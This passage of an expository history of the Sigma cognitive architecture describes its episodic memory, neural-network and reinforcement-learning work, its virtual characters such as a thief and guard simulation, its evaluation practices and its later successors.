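Ustun and colleagues tried the method on Frozen Lake, a toy problem in OpenAI Gym's public collection of test environments. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and falling into a hole ends the trial. They set the reward at 12 for the goal and −8 for a hole. The ice is slippery, so each move takes the agent to one of three neighbouring cells with equal probability.

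The plain version had difficulty finding a path. Ustun and colleagues then had the agent also learn from experience the positions of the holes and an action model, which gives the probability of each result of a move. Rules used this knowledge to estimate the chance that a move would end in a hole, and made risky moves less likely as the experiment went on. The agent then reached the goal in 79% of test trials on average.

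They call the improvement drastic, but its size is unknown because they give no success rate for the plain version. They also do not say how often the best possible player would succeed, which matters because even a good move on the ice can go wrong. The result supports their point that rules, learned probabilities and reinforcement learning can work together in one graph. However, the basic method did poorly on a toy problem until people added rules about avoiding holes.

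### Building a memory for episodes

Sigma's semantic memory, its memory for facts, works as a classifier. It stores the probability of each concept and, for each concept, the probabilities of its features. Given some features, the graph multiplies the evidence to find the likely concept, then sends messages back to predict the missing features. For example, an object with four legs that isn't alive is probably a table or a walking frame, and the memory can then estimate its weight.

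Episodic memory records what happened to the agent and when. An early version of Sigma had a special module for learning episodes. By 2014, Rosenbloom had replaced it with the classifier design used for semantic memory, with time in place of the concept. For example, episodic memory learns how many legs an object had at time 4, whereas semantic memory learns how many legs dogs usually have.

Handling time complicated the design, because an agent must separate what is true now from what it remembers. Sigma therefore has a second set of predicates for the remembered past. Each feature needs three conditionals: one learns the present value, another compares the present with past values to choose an episode, and a third retrieves that episode's features. All three share one function, so what Sigma learns through one is available to the others.

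Rosenbloom tested the memory by showing it four objects:

| Time | Concept | Colour | Alive | Mobile | Legs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walker | Silver | No | Yes | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | Human | White | Yes | Yes | 2 | 150 |
| 3 | Human | Brown | Yes | Yes | 2 | 125 |
| 4 | Dog | Silver | Yes | Yes | 4 | 50 |

He then gave it partial descriptions as cues. "Silver" fits both the walker and the dog, and Sigma retrieved the dog, the more recent one. For "not alive, four legs", it retrieved the walker, because matching both features outweighed recency. No episode fits "not alive, two legs", and Sigma retrieved the human from time 3, partly because leg count has more possible values than alive status, and the learning procedure rates correct values higher when there are more alternatives. The number of values a programmer lists for a feature therefore affects which episode Sigma retrieves.

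Sigma also stores its cues as new episodes. When the last cue was "not alive", Sigma retrieved the earlier cue "not alive, two legs" and filled in the missing features from time 1. This produced a silver walker with two legs, which Sigma had never encountered. Rosenbloom had not planned this ability to combine episodes and discovered it only by running the system.

The more interesting surprise was that Sigma's learning rule made memories fade. In every cycle, Sigma raises the weight of the present moment and then rescales the weights of all moments. If it added 0.25 and divided every weight by 1.25, a new episode would start at 0.2 and decline exponentially, to 0.16, then 0.128. Retrieving an episode also sends a message back to the function for time, which raises that episode's weight. The overall effect resembles base-level activation, a built-in quantity in ACT-R that makes recently and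 frequently used memories easier to recall, but Sigma produced it through learning, without a separate mechanism. The resemblance is loose, since activation in ACT-R falls as a power of elapsed time, and Rosenbloom did not try to match human data.

Some parts of episodic memory were new. Rosenbloom wrote a generator that creates the extra predicates and conditionals from templates. He raised the learning rate for features so that Sigma could learn an episode from a single exposure, lowered the rate for time, and made Sigma rescale its functions by division instead of subtraction. These additions are fairly small for a whole kind of memory, but the generator is program code, and without it somebody would have to write those conditionals by hand.

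### Adding neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a curved function, often the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Sigma could already multiply and add through its messages. In 2016, the group found that it could run feedforward networks, in which information moves only from input to output, with one extension that let conditionals apply functions such as the sigmoid. One conditional could then represent a whole layer, with the weights stored in the conditional's function.

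Learning the weights took more work. *Toward a Neural-Symbolic Sigma* (Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun, 2017) describes two attempts. In one, target propagation, the network sends desired values backwards, and each layer learns from the difference between its desired and actual output. This suited Sigma's two-way links, but it required running the sigmoid in reverse, which is possible only for numbers between 0 and 1. Desired values inside the network could fall outside that range, so Sigma had to cut them off. The method did not give reasonable results on any of the group's three standard datasets, and they suspected that the cut-offs were the cause.

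They then added backpropagation, the standard method, which sends errors backwards. Sigma requires all messages on a link to describe the same kind of thing, so errors could not travel back along links that carried the units' outputs. The group built a second, backward network beside the first and made the two share their weights. Three further changes were necessary:

- Sigma needed a way to compute the difference between the network's output and the correct answer. The group adapted a mechanism that it already used to compare the current situation with a goal.
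- The compiler had to add links that carry each layer's forward inputs across to the backward network.
- An exception to the usual multiplication rule had to keep those inputs out of the error that Sigma passes further back.

In the simplest case, a weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the input to the weight, the output error and the slope of the sigmoid. Suppose a weight of 0.8 receives an input of 0.5. Their product is 0.4, and the sigmoid of 0.4 gives an output of about 0.6. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.4 and the slope is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.0048, to 0.8048.

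Rosenbloom and colleagues compared Sigma with PyBrain, an ordinary machine-learning library, using the same settings for both.

| Task | Result for both programs | PyBrain, seconds per epoch | Sigma, seconds per epoch | Sigma, ms per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying iris flowers | 91.7% correct | 0.082 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Predicting a robot arm's position | Error of 0.173 | 3.51 | 54.33 | 8 |
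| Recognising handwritten digits | 86.7% correct | 9.8 | 1,029.2 | 103 |

The identical results are good evidence that Sigma carried out backpropagation correctly, though the iris test had only twelve flowers. But Sigma was much slower. Fifty epochs on the digits would take it more than fourteen hours, compared with about eight minutes for PyBrain. The group expected better message formats and graphics processors to narrow the gap.

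They also used small networks to learn rewards, future values and moves in the earlier row of cells. The agent learned to move towards the goal from either side, and each cycle took 12 milliseconds, compared with 62 for the version that stored full distributions. In the same run, the agent still learned its action model as a probability distribution, so both kinds of learning could be used in one task.

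By then "gradient descent" covered several procedures. Sigma had a fairly complex version for probabilities and a simpler one for the vectors that represented words. Its neural networks used the simpler version, with errors as gradients. All of these procedures adjust a function at a factor node using the messages that arrive there. It seems fair to call this a single mechanism, though people chose its settings for each use.

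### One memory or several

Most researchers on cognitive architectures divide long-term memory differently. In 2017, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom published the Standard Model of the Mind, later renamed the Common Model of Cognition, to set out what the field agreed on about humanlike minds. They drew mainly on Soar, Sigma and ACT-R, which Lebiere works on. The model has a working memory, modules for perception and action, and two long-term memories, each with its own ways of learning. Procedural memory holds skills, typically as rules for acting, and declarative memory holds facts and experiences.

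Rosenbloom thus helped write a consensus that his own architecture departed from. In Sigma, skills and facts are both conditionals in one graph, and they differ in the patterns and functions they use. Rosenbloom considered memory and learning the biggest disagreement between Sigma and the model, and he argued for leaving the question open.

Rosenbloom's main argument was that a few general mechanisms, if they can produce the same abilities as separate modules, give a simpler explanation with wider reach. The abilities described above show that they can, at least in part. He added that behaviour alone may not reveal which design a mind has, because Sigma's kinds of memory and learning all operate in parallel within a cycle, as separate modules would. Soar's earlier attempt to build a fact memory from general mechanisms had failed on this point. In *Supraarchitectural Capability Integration*,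 he returned to that failure and proposed three general extensions in Sigma to remedy it.

Rosenbloom also thought two categories of memory, procedural and declarative, might be too few. The group's speech recogniser used a hidden Markov model, a network that infers a sequence of hidden states, such as the sounds in a word, from noisy evidence. He regarded this model as a blend of procedural and declarative memory. Neural networks can choose actions in response to a pattern, as rules do, but they are not rules.

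He conceded that Sigma did not yet have all the kinds of learning the model requires, so nobody could say that its general mechanisms were sufficient. He also conceded that an agent must either learn or start with the knowledge that turns the graph into, say, an episodic memory. If the agent starts with that knowledge, it is hard to distinguish from a built-in module.

The second concession is significant because Sigma did not learn the structures that its episodic memory and reinforcement learning depend on. A generator creates the conditionals for episodic memory in a fixed pattern, and people wrote the template for reinforcement learning. One could therefore describe Sigma as having an episodic module made of conditionals, and the dispute would then be about how nature or an engineer builds the module. That question still matters, because shared parts make it easier for kinds of memory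 to combine, but it is narrower than whether minds have separate memories at all.

Brain data have not settled this question. A team led by Andrea Stocco matched the Common Model's components to brain circuits and compared it with standard proposals from neuroscience. Rosenbloom reports that the Common Model performed better. But the team did not test it against a single general memory, and different regions of one graph could also correspond to different brain regions.

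### What gradient descent could not learn

Gradient descent changes numbers in functions that already exist. It cannot create a new conditional, so it cannot give Sigma a rule that nobody anticipated. In Soar, chunking created such rules.

Rosenbloom tried for years to add chunking to Sigma, but every attempt failed, whether it was meant to produce only rules or every kind of structure that a conditional can express. He had followed Newell's advice to let the architecture guide him, and he wondered afterwards whether the guidance was insufficient or he had been "too tone deaf" to hear it. The richness of Sigma's language is probably part of the difficulty. Soar can trace which facts led to a result because each of its rules either fires or does not. A result in Sigma may depend on thousands of numerical messages, many passed in both directions, so it is much less clear which of them a new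 conditional should preserve.

Any ability that required a new structure, such as the quick way of playing the ultimatum game, therefore still waited for a programmer.

The same gap limited how much an agent could learn, because each new feature needed its own predicate and conditionals before Sigma could learn about it. The semantic and episodic tests used four concepts and six features, so they give little idea how well these memories would work with the enormous number of facts a person knows.

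In 2014, Rosenbloom suggested exploring whether templates like those for episodic memory, combined with gradient descent, could yield other essential kinds of learning. Templates can create structure automatically, but only in forms that somebody has designed in advance. Later, Jincheng Zhou worked with Ustun on a new Python formulation of Sigma designed for continuous data, and Rosenbloom thought it might eventually support a version of chunking.

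## Virtual humans built with Sigma, and how the project was judged

The Army paid for Sigma because it wanted virtual humans, so the group had to make Sigma's kinds of reasoning and learning work together in a character. Ustun and colleagues took their requirements from Bill Swartout, the institute's director of technology. Under these requirements, a virtual human should perceive its surroundings, act on its own, communicate naturally, form models of other minds, show appropriate emotions and adapt through experience. The group built several small characters, each with some of these abilities.

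### A thief and a guard

The most ambitious project was a simulated shop theft, which Ustun and Rosenbloom presented in 2015 and described again, with small changes, in 2018. An intruder enters a store with shelves and two doors, finds a particular item, grabs it and runs for either the door it came in through or the door nearest the item. A guard tries to reach that door first. The guard can't recognise the intruder as a thief until the intruder grabs the item, but then knows at once, as if from a security camera.

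The intruder starts without a map of the store, which is a grid of 31×31 cells. It must learn where the objects are while working out which cell it is in, a problem roboticists call simultaneous localisation and mapping. Its reading of its own position may be off by a cell, and it then misplaces every object that it locates relative to itself.

Sigma uses one conditional for each of the two coordinates. The conditional for x adds the distance to an object to the intruder's own position, which gives the object's position on the map. Both positions are condacts, so messages also travel back from the map to the intruder. For illustration, suppose the intruder could be at x = 9, 10 or 11 with equal probability and sees a shelf five cells further along. With a blank map, the shelf could be at 14, 15 or 16. But if the intruder has already learned that the shelf is at 15 with probability 0.8, and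 at 14 or 16 with probability 0.1 each, its estimate of its own position changes to 10 with probability 0.8, and 9 or 11 with probability 0.1 each.

Storing the coordinates separately takes 62 numbers per object, instead of 961 for a full grid. But Sigma then can't record that a shelf is either in one corner of the store or in the diagonally opposite one, because the separate coordinates would make all four corners look possible.

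The guard also has to guess where the intruder is going. It considers two possible goals, which reward the intruder for reaching either its entry door or the door nearest the item. For each goal, the guard uses reinforcement learning to find the value, from 0 to 10, of every move from every location. When it sees the intruder move, it looks up the value of that move under both goals, multiplies each value by 0.1 and treats the results as evidence about which goal the intruder has.

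Suppose, again with invented values, that the move is worth 8 to an intruder heading for its entry door and 2 to one heading for the nearest door. Scaling gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the guard considers the entry door four times as likely as the nearest one. If the values were 8 and 6, scaling would give 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling to add up to 1, and the guard would be much less sure.

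With this method, the guard doesn't have to project and compare the intruder's possible paths. Ustun and colleagues report that the guard very quickly identified the correct door, but they don't say how many trials they ran or how often the guard caught the intruder.

A weakness of the method is that it treats the value of a move as if it were the probability that the intruder would make it. An intruder beside the nearest door stays close to it whichever way it steps. Suppose that, for an intruder heading for that door, a step towards it has a value of 9 and a step away has a value of 7, while the step away has a value of only 4 for an intruder heading for the entry door. If the intruder steps away, the guard still favours the nearest door, by 0.64 to 0.36, although an intruder with that goal would have stepped towards it. A fully Bayesian guard would calculate how likely each kind of intruder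 was to choose that step over the alternatives. This may not have mattered in a store with only two doors.

Sigma decided where a character should go, and SmartBody, a character animation program, found a path and moved the body. SmartBody also sent Sigma a list of the objects in view and their distances, so Sigma did not have to recognise them in images. Sigma combined the intruder's rules for immediate decisions, the probabilistic map and the learned values in one kind of graph, with one basic learning mechanism. Ustun and colleagues argue that other architectures would need several modules for the two kinds of learning, if they could do it at all. That is plausible given how Soar and ACT-R work, but the team did not build the same store in either to check.

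### Searching by surprise

Another character had to find an item in a similar virtual space, this time built in the Unity game engine, without any instructions on how to search. It relied on appraisals, the automatic assessments that many psychologists consider the basis of emotion. The group reasoned that people have little voluntary control over much of emotion, so the fixed architecture should produce it. In *Towards Emotion in Sigma* (2015), Rosenbloom, Gratch and Ustun took a first step by adding appraisals of expectedness and desirability and using them to direct attention. Rosenbloom had made no real progress on emotion in his earlier work with Soar.

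Sigma's measure of surprise adapts a theory from Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, in which an observation is surprising to the extent that it changes the observer's beliefs. Sigma already changes its stored functions in every learning phase, so to measure surprise it only has to compare each function before and after the change. In the earlier example of dog colours, a silver dog changed the stored probabilities five times as much as a white dog did, so it would also be more surprising. For the searching agent, an object usually causes the most surprise when the agent first sees it and adds it to the map.

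Desirability measures how close the current state is to the goal. Sigma calculates it from the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes. Suppose a cell contains either the item or something else, and the goal assigns probability 1 to the item. If the agent currently gives the item a probability of 0.36, the sum is √0.36 = 0.6 and the distance is √0.4, or about 0.63. If further observation raises the probability to 0.81, the distance falls to √0.1, or about 0.32. The agent is therefore drawn to places where the item seems likely to be.

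Sigma combines surprise S and desirability D into attention by approximating the formula that it also uses to combine the suggestions of separate actions:

attention = S + D − SD

In an invented example, a new but irrelevant object might have a surprise of 0.6 and a desirability of 0.1, which gives an attention of 0.64. The item, if the agent had already seen it, might have a surprise of 0.1 and a desirability of 0.9, which gives 0.91. The agent goes to the object with the highest attention, so it heads for the item if the item is visible and otherwise for something new.

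When no unvisited object is in view, the agent uses a third appraisal, familiarity, which counts how often Sigma has updated each part of the map. The agent picks one of the least familiar locations at random and goes there. Ustun and colleagues call the attraction to surprising objects and unfamiliar places curiosity, and they gave surprising objects priority.

The agent found the item in every run, though Ustun and colleagues say it could take significantly longer than an algorithm designed for the task. This success is weak evidence that surprise helped, because an agent that keeps going to the least familiar part of a limited space will eventually see all of it anyway. They don't report a comparison of search times with and without surprise, which would be needed to tell whether it helped. The model does show that Sigma could obtain usable appraisals largely from things it already computed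 for learning and decisions.

Damgaard, Pedersen and Bak, roboticists outside the group, drew on the control mechanisms of Soar and Sigma in *Escaping Local Minima Via Appraisal Driven Responses* to design robots that use appraisals to get out of impasses. This Aalborg team also criticised Sigma's factor graphs, but evidently found its ideas about control worth keeping.

### Conversation and speech

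The group also rebuilt the mind of a virtual human from a system that trains junior US Navy leaders to handle conversations with subordinates and colleagues. The original used one tool for the branching script and another for recognising what the trainee meant. In Sigma, operators for speaking and listening moved the character through the script. A probabilistic network compared the words of the trainee's sentence with the one to three replies the script allowed at that point. If no reply had a probability above 0.5, the character asked the trainee to try again.

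The copy ran in real time and could hold a dialogue comparable to the original's. It was one of the few Sigma characters that the group could compare with a working system, although it was rather simple. The trainee typed instead of speaking, and people calculated the word probabilities outside Sigma and loaded them in. The group hoped to make the character more sophisticated but had not done so when they described it.

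In a separate line of work, Himanshu Joshi, Rosenbloom and Ustun used Sigma to recognize speech, according to abstracts in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Publications*. They started in 2014 with isolated words from a speaker whose voice the system had learned, using the same knowledge structures and inference algorithm as for thought. Sigma's existing templates and learning algorithm supplied most of the structure and numbers automatically. In 2016 they moved on to fluent speech from any speaker, and Sigma identified phones, the individual sounds that make up words, as the audio arrived. They extended the front end that prepares the sound for recognition but added no new mechanisms to the architecture.

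This was a real advance for Sigma, because cognitive architectures had usually left speech to an outside module, but it was a modest step in speech technology. Recognising phones is only one stage in understanding a sentence, and by 2018 Ustun and colleagues credited deep neural networks with the best results in perception. The group fairly presented the work as evidence that speech recognition was feasible in Sigma. Rosenbloom admits in his memoir that he read about speech but never came close to professional competence in it, and that this may have hurt the work. The thief, the guard and the naval character all ran without the speech recogniser, so the group never showed a virtual human that listened, reasoned and acted in one system.

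### Exploration in place of experiments

All these characters were proofs of concept. The group usually reported that a character worked, sometimes with a success rate, but rarely compared it with another system or with people. The project's web page, *Research* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies), describes the work as still in the basic research stage.

Rosenbloom doesn't dispute this description. He calls himself an explorer and says controlled experiments sometimes felt like afterthoughts, added to get papers published. He judged an architecture by its breadth and simplicity, whether it worked as hoped, and how much insight it gave him. In his view, controlled experiments mostly show more precisely whether an architecture works, which leaves out much of what he cared about. They also tend to test parts of an architecture, while he was interested in the whole.

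He compares his approach to the early naturalists', who travelled to find new species before anyone had a theory to test on them. AI worked in a similar way when it had more unexplored topics than researchers. He argues that as rigorous methods became available for some problems, researchers lost respect for looser methods, even on problems the rigorous ones couldn't yet handle. He thinks researchers should use the strongest method available for each problem, and shouldn't avoid an important problem because the available methods are weak.

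This defence is partly convincing. A survey that Rosenbloom cites counted 195 cognitive architectures, and each needs added knowledge before it can do anything, so it would be hard to compare them fairly. He says that several workshops and papers have tried to establish rigorous ways to evaluate architectures and that none truly succeeded.

But it doesn't excuse the missing comparisons in the virtual human work. By Rosenbloom's own rule, the group should have used the strongest method available, and it would have been fairly easy to run the searching agent with surprise turned off or to record how often the guard caught the thief. Ustun and colleagues also went beyond exploration when they called Sigma one of the most promising approaches to building humanlike characters, a claim that needs evidence comparing Sigma with other approaches.

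They also argued that a modeller who starts from a validated architecture only has to validate the added knowledge. They suggested that matching an architecture to the Common Model of Cognition is a sort of validation. This argument helps Soar and ACT-R more than Sigma, since Rosenbloom reports that Sigma is less complete than those two and further from the consensus.

Most of Rosenbloom's later papers appeared in niche venues because the leading ones no longer accepted largely exploratory work, and he blames his preference for such work for his greater difficulty in getting grants late in his career. The Army's steady support protected Sigma from much of this. He also thinks he paid too little attention to applications, which can reveal things about an architecture that its designer would otherwise miss. He considers it one of Sigma's biggest omissions that the group never connected it to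 a major knowledge graph, a large database of facts and the relations between them. Doing so would have shown how its memory coped with far more than a handful of concepts.

### Prizes and a small audience

Sigma was received most warmly at the conferences on artificial general intelligence. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies records that Rosenbloom won the 2011 Kurzweil Award for best AGI idea with a paper on reusing memory mechanisms for problem solving. He won the best-paper award in 2012 for his work on reinforcement learning. In both papers, he built a familiar ability from parts Sigma already had, the kind of reuse he valued most in Sigma.

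Rosenbloom enjoyed these conferences because their participants were still exploring, although he acknowledged that much of the work there strayed from what academics consider respectable. He also saw a risk that a field separated from the mainstream would become insular, and he kept attending traditional conferences. Sigma never attracted a community like Soar's. Rosenbloom considers Soar clearly his most influential work, and in 2018 he and Laird shared the Herbert A. Simon Prize for it.

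### Sigma after Rosenbloom

Anyone can still obtain the original program, which the USC Institute for Creative Technologies released under a BSD licence. The licence lets people use and change the code with few restrictions. *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture* gives the current release as Sigma38.

Zhou and Ustun presented PySigma, their Python redesign of Sigma, in 2021. They considered weak support for continuous variables the most serious limitation of the existing program. They demonstrated the new design with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a few uncertain quantities and generate similar data from them. The published code, TownesZhou's *PySigma*, runs on PyTorch, a neural network library. The original group had instead built its neural networks out of Sigma's own messages. PySigma requires Python 3.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting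 in 2023.

In his 2022 dissertation, Demski proposed a more general layer beneath Sigma's factor graphs that could implement them and much else. Joshi worked on a fast, stripped-down version of Sigma in C++. These projects addressed the old problems of speed and generality, but they did so with new programs that were not finished replacements for the original.

Under Ustun's leadership, the work on virtual characters moved further from Sigma and turned to other methods for teaching characters basic individual and team behaviour, particularly reinforcement learning with several agents. For example, in a 2023 paper listed by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, Timothy Aris, Ustun and Rajay Kumar used Unity's machine-learning tools to train simulated characters to take cover from up to three enemies on models of real terrain. The people best placed to use Sigma for virtual characters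 had chosen other methods, though Rosenbloom still hoped that its richness would prove useful later.

Rosenbloom had planned to give Sigma a personality, but he put this aside when he became ill, and he retired in 2022. In his 2025 memoir, he still sees untapped potential in Sigma, including for serious applications, but leaves it to others to pursue. He claims that Sigma fundamentally extended the search for elegant architectures, but allows that it may turn out to be neither the best nor the most beautiful way to build a mind. He planned further research on more abstract subjects, such as the Common Model and maps of the technologies that make up a mind. He did not expect to do any more serious programming unless he could not resist giving Sigma a personality.

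By then, large language models had changed what people expected of a general system. Rosenbloom credits generative AI with "awe-inspiring generality" but sees a "dangerous incompleteness" in it, and he expected this combination to revive interest in cognitive architectures. He cites a 2023 project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who gave a language model a record of past events and ways to reflect and plan, and had it control the inhabitants of a simulated town. Many of today's agents have a similar design, in which a fixed program gives the model memory and tools and runs it in a repeating cycle of action. These agents partly fit his expectation, although the program is often much simpler than Soar or Sigma and most of the ability comes from the model.

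These agents can converse freely, write software and operate computers, which is far more than anyone achieved with Sigma. They get most of their knowledge from training on enormous amounts of text, while Sigma's builders wrote conditionals for each task. Sigma has two main advantages. It can learn in every cycle, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. Its beliefs are also easier to inspect, since a programmer can read the guard's 0.8 and 0.2 directly from a predicate and trace them to the conditional that produced them. But the guard could only choose between the two goals its programmers had given it, so it could not have handled a thief with a third plan.
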